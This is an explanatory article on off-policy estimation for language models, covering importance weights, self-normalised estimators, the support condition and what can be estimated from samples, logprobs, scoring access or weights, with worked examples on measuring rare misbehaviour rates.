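# Off-policy estimation for language models: what can be measured from another policy's samples, and with what access

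## Target policy, sampling policy and the quantity to be estimated

Off-policy estimation uses samples from one source of random outcomes to learn about a different source. The basic technique goes back to physics calculations of the late 1940s. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. In that field, a "policy" is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy in this sense because it gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The software around the model then picks a response at random.

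People who build or test language models want to know, for example, how often a model's responses contain dangerous instructions or how highly users rate them. The obvious method is to sample many responses from the model and calculate the frequency or average rating. Off-policy methods are useful when the available responses came from another model, or from the same model under different settings.

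A language model's policy is the probability distribution over responses produced by the model together with its prompt format and decoding settings (the rules for choosing words from the model's probabilities). The target policy, π, is the one being studied. The sampling policy, μ, also called the behaviour policy or the proposal, is the one that produced the samples. An estimate is on-policy if it uses samples from π and off-policy if it uses samples from another policy.

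### How a response gets its probability

A language model works in tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole common words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put the size of a typical vocabulary in the order of ten thousand tokens. The model reads the prompt x and computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the draw is a special end token. The probability of a whole response y with tokens y₁ to y_T is therefore a product:

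π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The autoregressive factorisation writes the probability of a response as the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. It involves no approximation, and Baptista and colleagues point out that sampling token by token draws exactly from the distribution over whole responses. The product includes the end token's probability. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, then the full stop 0.2, then the end token 0.9. The complete response "Yes." has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the probability that a response begins with "Yes." is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

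Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, measured in nats. The log-probability, or logprob, of the same response is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Software works with the sum because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a logprob of about −139 and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. We will almost certainly never sample that exact response twice, so we can't estimate its probability by counting how often it appears.

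### What belongs to the policy

Temperature is one of two settings that act directly on the next-token probabilities. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) formulates it as dividing each token's logprob by T, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. A low T concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the single most probable token.

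Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p. Every token outside the set gets probability zero (*A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, 2022). The size of the set changes from one token to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples. After "2 + 2 =", the token "4" may hold 99% of the probability, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps only that token. After "I enjoy eating", the same threshold may keep fifty or more foods.

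The following table applies these settings to a made-up vocabulary of three tokens.

| Decoding settings | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Top-p 0.85, temperature 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.85 first, then temperature 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 first, then top-p 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

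The last two rows have the same nominal settings but are different policies because the settings are applied in a different order. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes selecting the set first and then applying the temperature. Software that applies the temperature first can produce token C, so a list of settings that omits the order does not determine the distribution.

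The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that precede the user's message, is also part of the policy. Every next-token probability depends on it, so the same model weights with two different system prompts define two policies.

Hidden reasoning is more awkward. Many models write a stretch of reasoning r before the answer a, and the user often sees only the answer. The factorisation gives the probability of r and a together. The probability of the answer alone is a sum over every reasoning text that could have led to it:

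π(a|x) = Σ_r π(r|x) × π(a|x, r)

That sum has too many terms to compute, so in practice the product formula can't be used with a log that keeps the answer but drops the reasoning. Such a log is still enough to count how often answers show misbehavior.

Since all these settings define the policy, changing any of them changes what is being measured. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce the variance of the scores. In the paper's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its probability of answering correctly at temperature 1 is uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. Its mean score is therefore 2/3. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so its mean score is 3/4, which is also correct but for a different policy.

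### Averages over responses, and quantities made of probabilities

Most questions about a policy π concern the mean of some score f(x, y) when π writes the response y to prompt x. The score can be anything computed for a response, such as 1 if it misbehaves and 0 if not, or a reward from a human rater. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies this mean for one prompt at a time, as the probability that a given query draws a harmful response. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) also averages over prompts, and its f is a human judgement of quality. Estimating either mean from π's own samples requires only the responses and a way to score them, not the probabilities π assigns to them.

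It helps to decide early which prompts the average covers. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes a single prompt, a fixed bank of prompts and a whole population of prompts, and an interval that is right for one can be badly wrong for another. Miller shows why with questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The choice of question contributes 1/12 to the variance of a score, and the randomness of the answer contributes 1/6. Drawing K answers per question reduces the second contribution to 1/(6K) but does not change the first, so even unlimited resampling removes only two thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest requires more questions.

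Other quantities have the probabilities inside them. The probability of one given text is the plainest case. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy is, is the mean of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the mean, over responses from the first, of the log-ratio of the first probability to the second:

KL(π‖μ) = mean over y from π of log [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)]

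The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Its value depends on which policy comes first. Suppose only two responses are possible, π gives each a probability of 0.5, and μ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then KL(π‖μ) is 0.51 nats and KL(μ‖π) is 0.37 nats. KL(π‖μ) is infinite if μ gives zero probability to a response that π can produce, which can easily happen when μ uses top-p sampling.

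Nobody computes the KL divergence exactly for neural models, because the sum runs over infinitely many possible texts (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). The usual estimate averages the log-ratio over responses drawn from the first policy. This requires the logprobs of each response under both models, and so some form of scoring access, the ability to submit a text and get back its token probabilities. The estimate can be negative, although the true value cannot. In the two-response example, the response that μ favours contributes −0.59 and the other contributes 1.61, so the average of three draws is negative one time in eight.

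The two groups overlap slightly, because probabilities can sometimes replace sampling. On a multiple-choice test where the first token is the answer, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score instead of sampling an answer and grading it, which eliminates the randomness of the answer. He limits this advice to evaluations without chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model generates no text between the question and the answer.

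### The on-policy baseline

Any off-policy estimate has to compete with simply sampling from the target, so it is worth knowing how good simple sampling is.

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Its bias is the difference between its average over endless repetitions of the study and the true value. Its variance is the mean squared distance of the estimate from that average. The standard error is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the estimate. More samples usually reduce the variance, but they don't reduce a bias that comes from sampling from the wrong distribution.

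Suppose a behaviour occurs with true rate p on one prompt, and k of n independent responses from π show it. The estimate k/n is unbiased, and its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 5% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, which is fine for most purposes. For rare behaviours, it is more useful to look at the relative error, which is the standard error divided by p. This is close to 1/√(np), so it depends only on the expected number of events, np, and a relative error of 10% takes about a hundred expected events however rare the behaviour is.

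| True rate | Chance of no event in 10,000 samples | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically none | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 99,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 100 million |

When the sample contains no events, the formula fails because the estimate k/n = 0 gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows the resulting intervals shrinking to a single point on real benchmark data, and *Scoring What Matters* notes that the same happens with the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed data.

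A better bound comes from the chance of seeing no events in n draws, which is (1−p)ⁿ if the true rate is p. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one event with at least 95% probability, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a seminal discussion of why zero events do not mean zero risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff use the 3/n rule for side effects not observed in a trial. With zero events, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend have upper limits a little under 4/n, because a two-sided interval allots half of its 5% error probability to the lower end.

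With 10,000 clean responses, the 3/n bound still allows a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 bad responses a day on a service that receives a million such queries daily. Angell and colleagues consider a rate of one in a million at the same volume, which still produces one harmful output a day on average. Ruling out any higher rate would take three million clean samples for a single prompt.

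The paper's baseline used 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, sampled at temperature 1.0 from each of five safety-trained open models. This required more than three million responses per model, all scored by an automatic judge. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one to 74.0% across 10,000 draws. For Olmo-3-7B, the least affected of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

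The rise is striking, but it reflects both a change of policy, from greedy decoding to temperature 1.0, and a change in the number of draws. Judge errors could also inflate it. With 10,000 draws per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe requests at least once. If the true rate is about 1 in 10,000, the same number of draws is expected to produce only one event, so the estimate has a relative error of 100%.

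### Four ways to end up with the wrong samples

In evaluation, off-policy samples most commonly come from logs of an earlier model. Human ratings are expensive and lag behind releases, so, as Xiang and colleagues describe, the labelled responses are often from that model rather than the one being evaluated.

The policy also changes when the decoding settings or system prompt change. For example, responses that a team collected at temperature 1.0 come from a different policy than the one it later deploys at 0.7 with a top-p cutoff.

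In reinforcement learning, one copy of the model generates responses while another learns from them. By the time the learner uses a response, its weights have changed, so the sampler is stale.

In the fourth case, the sampling policy differs from the target policy by design. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful responses common, then sample from the altered model because the original produces such responses too rarely to count.

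In all four, a plain average of the scores estimates the mean under μ. Suppose an earlier model misbehaved in 5% of its responses and its successor misbehaves in 1%. Averaging 100,000 logged responses from the earlier model will give about 5%, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. That estimate is about four points too high for the successor, and a larger log would reduce only the standard error. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls direct averaging severely biased in a setting where the logs come from an unknown mixture of model configurations.

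Many published safety tests have a milder form of the problem. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), most alignment benchmarks supply a fixed set of candidate responses that does not depend on the model under test, and a good result gives only a loose guarantee about what the model itself writes. Correcting the average, where possible, means weighting each response by the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), called its importance weight.

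## Reweighting samples by importance weights

If the target policy writes a response three times as often as the sampling policy does, its importance weight w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x) is 3, and each sampled copy counts three times in the average. Weighting turns a mean under μ into a mean under π, and the proof takes one line:

mean of f under π = Σ_y π(y|x) × f(x, y) = Σ_y μ(y|x) × [π(y|x) / μ(y|x)] × f(x, y) = mean of w × f under μ

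The middle step only multiplies and divides by μ(y|x). Setting f to 1 for every response shows that the mean weight under μ is 1.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and C is the misbehaviour.

| Response | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 4.44 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

The unweighted frequency of C in samples from μ tends to 1%. Counting each C ten times gives 0.01 × 10 = 10%, which is its rate under π. This estimate is unnecessary with three responses, since π(C) is already in the table. But a real behaviour such as giving dangerous instructions covers too many responses to list, so estimating its rate requires sampling responses and checking which of them show it.

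The method has roots in both physics and survey statistics. Barton, Nakayama and Schruben (2017) date Herman Kahn's work on making random simulation more efficient to 1948–52. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, then put the problem in terms of mathematical statistics and presented importance sampling as one of three ideas for reaching a given accuracy with fewer samples. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, considered surveys in which some members of the population were more likely to be sampled than others, and corrected for this by dividing each observation by its probability of selection. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied importance weights to sequences of decisions, using data from one policy to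 evaluate another.

### The support condition

The proof divides by μ(y|x), so it fails for a response that has zero probability under μ. The exact requirement, known as the support condition, is that μ gives a positive probability to every response for which π(y|x) × f(x, y) is not zero (Owen, 2025, *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*).

Top-p sampling can easily violate the requirement that the sampling policy give some probability to every output π can produce. Suppose A, B and C are single tokens and the team collected its samples with a top-p threshold of 0.95. A and B together hold 99% of μ's probability, so the software drops C and rescales the other two to 0.909 and 0.091. No sample, however large, will then contain C, so its estimated rate is zero when the true rate under π is 10%. No weight can fix this because there are no samples of C to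 reweight. The estimated rate of B is still correct, because its weight is now 0.40/0.091 = 4.4, and 0.091 × 4.4 gives 40%.

The opposite mismatch does not bias the estimate of the mean. If μ generates responses that π never would, they get zero weight, and the only effect is that those samples are wasted.

Precup and colleagues require a "soft" behaviour policy, one that gives every action a positive probability in every state. A language model sampled at an ordinary temperature with no cut-off meets this stronger requirement, because it gives every token a positive probability.

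Meeting the support condition makes the mean correct, but the variance can still be infinite (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo* lecture). A mild difference in response length is enough to cause this. Suppose π stops after each token with probability 0.1 and μ with probability 0.2, and the two are otherwise identical, so their mean lengths are ten and five tokens. Each further token multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and the chance that μ gets that far by 0.8. The contribution to the mean squared weight therefore grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.125² = 1.0125 per token, and the sum over all lengths diverges. Capping response length makes the variance finite, though it may still be very large.

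### The ordinary and the self-normalised estimator

Given n responses from μ with weights w₁ to w_n and scores f₁ to f_n, the ordinary estimator is the average of the weighted scores:

ordinary estimate = (w₁f₁ + … + w_nf_n) / n

The ordinary estimate is unbiased at every sample size, by the identity above, but it can give impossible values in a small sample. If ten draws from μ happened to be seven A's, one B and two C's, the estimate of C's rate would be 2 × 10/10 = 2, or 200%.

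The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

self-normalised estimate = (w₁f₁ + … + w_nf_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

In the same ten draws, the weights add up to 28.3, and the two C's contribute 20 of that, so the self-normalised estimate is 71%. This is still far from 10%, but it is a possible rate, because a self-normalised estimate always lies between the lowest and highest scores in the sample.

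Self-normalisation introduces a bias. With a single draw, the weight cancels and the estimate is that draw's score, so the average estimate is μ's rate of 1%, with no correction. With two draws, the average estimate is 1.8%. As the number of draws n grows, the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. In this example it is about −0.69/n, or −0.07 percentage points with 1,000 draws, which is negligible compared with a standard error of about 3 points.

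In return, the self-normalised estimator works when the ratio π/μ is known only up to a constant. Suppose a target policy is defined by doubling a response's probability under μ for every point in its rating. The probabilities must then be rescaled to sum to one, and finding the scale factor would require a sum over every possible response. The factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the estimator, so 2 to the power of the rating can be used as the weight. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) presents the self-normalised form for this situation, and Owen (2025) gives the example of Bayesian statistics, where the scale factor of a posterior distribution often cannot be computed.

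Self-normalisation often reduces the variance too. Precup and colleagues explain that a rare response with a huge weight causes a large jump in the ordinary estimate, but a smaller one in the self-normalised estimate because the weight also appears in the denominator. The effect is clearest when the scores hardly vary. If every response scores 0.7, the self-normalised estimate is exactly 0.7, while the ordinary estimate is 0.7 times the average weight. With 1,000 draws from μ in the example, that average has a standard error of 0.045 around its true mean of 1.

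The self-normalised estimator has a stricter support requirement, however. Its denominator is correct only if μ can produce every response that π can, including those that score zero. The top-p sampler above never produces C, so the average weight tends to 0.90 and the self-normalised rate of B tends to 0.40/0.90 = 44% instead of 40%.

### From token logprobs to a weight

Both policies build a response token by token, so the weight of the response is a product of token ratios, with the end token included:

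w = [π(y₁|x) / μ(y₁|x)] × … × [π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) / μ(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

In practice software adds up each policy's logprobs, subtracts and takes the exponential:

w = exp(log π(y|x) − log μ(y|x))

The earlier response "Yes." has three tokens (the word, the full stop and the end token). If μ gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and π gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the token ratios are 1.2, 1.5 and 1, and their product, the weight, is 1.8. The summed logprobs are −1.82 under π and −2.41 under μ. Their difference is 0.59, and exp(0.59) is also 1.8.

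Software has to subtract the sampling policy's log-probability from the target policy's before taking the exponential. Otherwise both probabilities of a long response can round to zero, and their ratio becomes 0/0 even when the true weight is ordinary. For the self-normalised estimator, software can also subtract the largest log-weight from every log-weight before taking exponentials, because this scales all the weights by the same factor, which cancels.

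*Importance Sampling*, a page in the AI company Thinking Machines' developer documentation, shows the calculation in training code. For each token, the code subtracts the sampler's recorded logprob from the learner's and exponentiates the difference to get a ratio. It then adds up the weighted terms without multiplying the ratios together, so the result is generally not the ordinary importance-sampling estimate for whole responses, even though the page's formula looks like the whole-response identity.

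The full product can become extreme within a few steps. In one test by Precup and colleagues, the target policy chose the first of two actions with probability 0.8 and the behaviour policy chose it with probability 0.2. Each step had a ratio of either 4 or 1/4, so five first actions in a row had a combined weight of 1,024. Language models under comparison usually assign much closer probabilities, but their responses have more steps. If π gives each of 200 tokens 2% more probability than μ does, the response has a weight of 52.

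The product includes only the tokens that the policy generated. When a model works as an agent, its transcript also contains text from elsewhere, such as a user's replies or the output of a program it ran. If the user and the program respond in the same way to the same preceding text under both policies, the probabilities of that text cancel. The episode weights of Precup and colleagues likewise contain only action probabilities, although their environment is also random.

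### When the prompts differ

Prompts are random as well, and their probabilities are usually unknown. Let ρ(x) be the probability that a user sends prompt x. If both policies serve the same users, the prompt and response together have probability ρ(x)π(y|x) under the target and ρ(x)μ(y|x) under the sampler. The ratio is π(y|x)/μ(y|x) because ρ(x) cancels, so we don't need to know the prompt probabilities. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* uses the same set-up for recommendation systems. The customers come from one fixed distribution whichever algorithm serves them, and the weight involves only the probabilities of the recommendations.

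The prompt probabilities no longer cancel if the logs come from different traffic than the deployment of interest. The weight then needs a further factor, the prompt's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the logs. Suppose 80% of the logged prompts concern coding and 20% medicine, while the new service will receive half of each. Coding prompts get a factor of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and medical prompts get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the target policy misbehaves on 1% of coding prompts and 6% of medical ones, weighting the responses alone gives a rate of 2.0%, while adding the prompt factor gives 3.5%, the expected rate in the new service. These factors assume that the prompts within each category are distributed the same way in the logs and in deployment, which is hard to check. The support condition also applies to prompts, so logs with no medical prompts contain no information about behaviour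 on them.

A change of system prompt doesn't require such a factor, because the system prompt is part of the policy. The prompt x is then only the user's message, and each policy computes the response's probability given its own system prompt and x.

With many prompts, one can normalise the weights over the whole data set or within each prompt. Normalising over the whole data set makes the bias small once the data set is large. Normalising within each prompt gives every prompt equal influence, but the bias then depends on the number of responses per prompt. If a thousand prompts all behaved like the A/B/C example and each had two responses, normalising within each prompt would give an average estimate of 1.8% instead of 10%, and adding more prompts would reduce the variance but not the bias. In the doubled-ratings example, the weights must be normalised within each prompt because the scale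 factor differs from prompt to prompt and cancels only within a prompt. Each prompt then needs a good number of responses.

### Losing and gaining precision

Write θ for the true mean of f under π. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a formula for the variance of the ordinary estimator, which for one prompt is

variance = [Σ_y π(y|x)² f(x, y)² / μ(y|x) − θ²] / n

For the rate of C in the example, the bracket is 0.10²/0.01 − 0.10² = 0.99. With 1,000 samples from μ, the standard error is √(0.99/1,000) = 0.031. With 1,000 samples from π, the bracket is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and the standard error is 0.0095. Since 0.99/0.09 = 11, it takes 11,000 samples from μ to match 1,000 from π.

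Now suppose C is rarer under the target policy π, with probability 0.001, and more common under the sampling policy μ, with probability 0.10. Each policy divides the rest equally between A and B. The bracket is 0.001²/0.10 − 0.001² = 0.000009, so the standard error with 1,000 samples is 0.000095, or 9.5% of the true rate. On-policy sampling with 1,000 samples has a standard error of 0.0010, or 100% of the true rate, and would need about 111 times as many samples to reach the same standard error as off-policy sampling.

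| With 1,000 samples | C commoner under π | C commoner under μ |
|---|---|---|
| π(C) and μ(C) | 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.001 and 0.10 |
| Relative error, on-policy | 9.5% | 100% |
| Relative error, ordinary estimator | 31% | 9.5% |
| Relative error, self-normalised estimator | 29% | 10.5% |

The results follow from how often C appears. In the first case, μ produces about 10 C's where π would have produced 100. In the second, μ produces about 100 where π would have produced one, and 37% of on-policy samples of the same size would contain none. For a behaviour that consists of a single response, the ordinary estimate is the frequency of C times a known constant, and its relative error is √((1/μ(C) − 1)/n), which does not depend on π(C). In this simple case, reweighting gains or loses precision depending on whether μ produces the behaviour more or less often than π does.

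A better formula alone can't be relied on to recover the loss. Wang reports a lower bound from joint work with Agarwal and Dudík. When prompts vary richly and only limits on the scores' size and spread are known, no estimator can improve on the ordinary one's worst-case mean squared error by more than a constant factor. Doing better requires extra information, such as a good prediction of each response's score.

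Most behaviours take many forms, so the error also depends on how often μ produces each one. Suppose π misbehaves at a rate of 0.001, giving one harmful response with probability 0.0009 and another with probability 0.0001. As before, μ misbehaves in 10% of its responses, but it gives the first with probability only 0.001 and the second with probability 0.099. The relative error with 1,000 samples is now 90%, barely better than with on-policy sampling. The first response would be missing from 37% of such sets of 1,000 samples. These sets would put the rate at about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value, despite containing around a hundred examples of misbehaviour.

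The ideal sampling policy for the ordinary estimator gives each response a probability proportional to π(y|x) × |f(x, y)|. Chatterjee and Diaconis credit this choice to Kahn and Marshall. If f is 1 for misbehaving responses and 0 for all others, the ideal policy is the target policy restricted to misbehaving responses. Every sample then has a weight equal to the misbehaviour rate, so the variance is zero. Owen points out in the 2025 paper that nobody can use this policy directly, because computing the weight requires knowing the rate being estimated.

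The self-normalised estimator can't reach zero variance even in theory, because it also estimates its denominator. The bound in Owen's lecture implies that its relative error for a rare behaviour is at least about 2/√n, or 6.3% with 1,000 samples. The best sampling policy for this estimator shows the behaviour in half of its responses.

The lecture also includes an example where one attempt at importance sampling fails and another succeeds. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days, when the average is about 18. In 10,000 plain simulations, this happened twice. He first made every task four times as long on average and reweighted the results, but a single simulation out of 10,000 held 43% of the total weight. He next lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole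 project. With 200,000 simulations, he estimated the probability at 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 1% and a variance about 1,200 times smaller than that of plain simulation.

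## The ladder of access: what each level allows to be estimated

An importance weight requires two probabilities, π(y|x) and μ(y|x), and many people who have samples can't get both. Their access to each model determines what they can estimate. That access may be limited to a file of old responses, or it may include new responses, probabilities or the model itself.

### Six levels of access

The lowest level is a fixed set of texts. An auditor might receive 5,000 logged responses with no way to generate more. From these, the auditor can estimate how often a behaviour occurs under the policy that produced them, but the number of responses limits the precision.

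With fresh samples, the auditor chooses the prompts and the number of responses. Some interfaces also accept the beginning of a response and let the model continue it, so the auditor can estimate very small probabilities. In the earlier example, each token of a 200-token response has probability one half, so the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. An auditor who can supply any prefix can estimate this by sampling the next token 1,000 times at each of the 200 positions and multiplying the observed frequencies of the response's tokens. Each frequency has a relative error of about 3%, which gives the product a standard error of about a factor of 1.6. This method takes 200,000 requests, and it fails if any token in the response is too rare to appear in the samples at its position.

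The next level is samples with logprobs. The interface returns the logprob of each token the model generated, and sometimes the logprobs of the few most likely alternatives at the same position. It returns no logprobs for texts the model did not generate. Scoring access removes this restriction by letting the user submit any text.

The next level up is access to the full next-token distribution, the probability of every token in the vocabulary after any prefix. In principle, someone with scoring access could assemble it by submitting the prefix followed by each possible token in turn. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*), so doing this at every position in one 200-token response would take about 25.7 million submissions.

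The highest level is access to the weights, the model's learned parameters. Someone with the weights can sample and score responses without a provider's limits, and can modify the model to make a better sampling policy. The weights add no information about the policy itself, because the full next-token distributions already determine the probability of every response.

The table shows what each level of access to π lets you estimate. Each level includes everything above it. From the third row down, the KL column also assumes scoring access to μ.

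| Access to π | Rate of a behaviour under π | Entropy of π | KL(π‖μ) | Probability of a given text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed texts from π | Frequency in the texts | Upper bound, by scoring the texts with another model | Lower bound, by comparing frequencies with μ's texts | None for long texts |
| Fresh samples | Frequency, as precise as the budget allows | Same upper bound | Same lower bound | Product of next-token frequencies, if the user can supply prefixes |
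| Samples with logprobs | Frequency | Mean negative logprob | Mean log-ratio over π's samples | Exact, but only for texts that π generated |
| Scoring access | Weighted frequency in μ's samples | Weighted mean negative logprob over μ's samples | Weighted mean log-ratio over μ's samples | Exact, from one submission |
| Full next-token distributions | Same, also for a new temperature or top-p | Mean of summed next-token entropies | Mean of summed next-token KL divergences | Exact, for any decoding settings |
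| Weights | Same, with a purpose-built μ | Same | Same | Same |

### Reweighting needs access to both policies

To reweight μ's samples, we need only logprobs on its own output from μ, because μ generated the responses, but we need scoring access to π because π did not generate them.

Suppose a researcher can run an open-weight model and can also buy responses from a closed model whose interface returns logprobs on the model's output but not on text the researcher submits. The researcher can reweight the closed model's responses to estimate how often the open model misbehaves, but can't reweight the open model's responses to estimate how often the closed model does, because that would require the closed model's logprobs on those responses.

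A developer comparing its new model with its old one usually has both kinds of access. If the old logs lack logprobs, the developer can recompute them as long as the old model still exists, although the recomputed values may differ from those the sampler used.

Two models may also split text into different tokens. We then have no token ratios to multiply, but we can still subtract one model's total logprob for the response from the other's. The result is approximate because a model can often produce the same text through more than one sequence of tokens.

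### Entropy with and without logprobs

With logprobs, the entropy estimate is the average negative logprob of π's responses. For example, a toy policy that always writes 200 tokens, and at each position picks one of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of 65.0 nats. The negative logprob of its responses has a standard deviation of 9.3 nats, so 100 responses give a standard error of 0.93 nats, or 1.4% of the entropy.

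Without logprobs, you can estimate entropy by counting how often each response appears and computing the entropy of those frequencies, but this only works for short answers, such as a single letter on a multiple-choice test. In a million responses from the toy policy, the chance that any two are identical is about three in a million. If all of them differ, each has a frequency of one in a million, and the calculation gives log(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. It would give the same result for a policy whose entropy was ten times higher.

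Scoring π's responses with another model q gives an upper bound on π's entropy, because the mean of −log q(y|x) over those responses equals the entropy plus KL(π‖q), which is never negative. If q gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the bound for the toy policy would be 72.4 nats. Without π's probabilities, we can't tell how much of the 72.4 nats is entropy and how much is KL(π‖q).

Full next-token distributions reduce the error further. At each position in a sampled response, we can compute the entropy of the whole distribution instead of using only the logprob of the sampled token. The toy policy has the same distribution at every position, so the entropies sum to 65.0 for every response, and a single response gives the exact answer.

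### KL divergence

The same substitution works for KL divergence. Amini and colleagues replace each token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions after the same prefix, then sum these values along the response. In the earlier two-response example, the usual estimate averages draws of −0.59 and 1.61, while theirs gives 0.51 on every draw. Some variance remains with longer responses because different samples have different prefixes.

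This is Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the outcome. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimate stays unbiased and that its variance is never higher than the usual estimate's. The estimate also can't be negative, because none of its terms can be.

The test of the new method used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, before and after fine-tuning (further training) that made its film reviews more positive. It drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts, and the average KL divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the estimate's standard deviation was 0.16 with the usual method and 0.11 with the new one, about the same gain as from doubling the number of responses. The new method adds little computation because the models already compute the full distributions.

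A popular alternative, which Schulman proposed in 2020, adds μ(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log-ratio. The extra term has mean zero and prevents negative estimates, but it contains an importance weight, now with μ in the numerator. The fine-tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review that had been far more probable before fine-tuning, and these reviews had huge weights. The standard deviation was 2.54, and the average estimate was 6.28 instead of 6.76. Amini and colleagues attribute this bias to numerical instability. Another possible explanation is that the largest weights were too rare to appear in the sample. The gap of 0.48 implies that the sampled weights averaged about 0.52, when their true mean is 1.

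The choice of estimator also affected training. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned 18 models with the usual estimator and 18 with the new one, varying the penalty on KL divergence. Of the models with the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

When the responses come from an older copy of the model in training, the estimate also needs an importance weight. Computing it then requires probabilities from the old copy, the current copy, and the reference model from which the divergence is measured.

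With only texts from both policies, we can get a lower bound on the KL divergence, because sorting responses into categories never increases it. If π misbehaves in 5% of its responses and μ in 1%, KL(π‖μ) is at least 0.04 nats, but it could be a thousand times larger.

### Changing the temperature

Suppose a team sampled responses at temperature 1, logged the logprob of each sampled token, and now wants to study the same model at temperature 0.5. If p is the next-token distribution at temperature 1, the distribution at temperature T is

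π(token) = p(token)^(1/T) / Σ_v p(v)^(1/T)

The log is enough for the numerator. But the denominator is a sum over the whole vocabulary, and it changes with the prefix.

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the squares add up to 0.54, so token A rises from 0.70 to 0.91, a ratio of 1.30. Suppose that after a different prefix A again has probability 0.70, but thirty other tokens have 0.01 each. The squares add up to 0.493, and A rises to 0.99, a ratio of 1.42. The log contains the same logprob of −0.36 for A in both cases, although the correct ratios differ. If the difference recurred at each of 200 tokens, the two weights would differ by a factor of about 80 million.

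Self-normalisation doesn't solve this, because it cancels only the first token's denominator, which is the same for all responses to a prompt. The later denominators depend on the tokens sampled so far.

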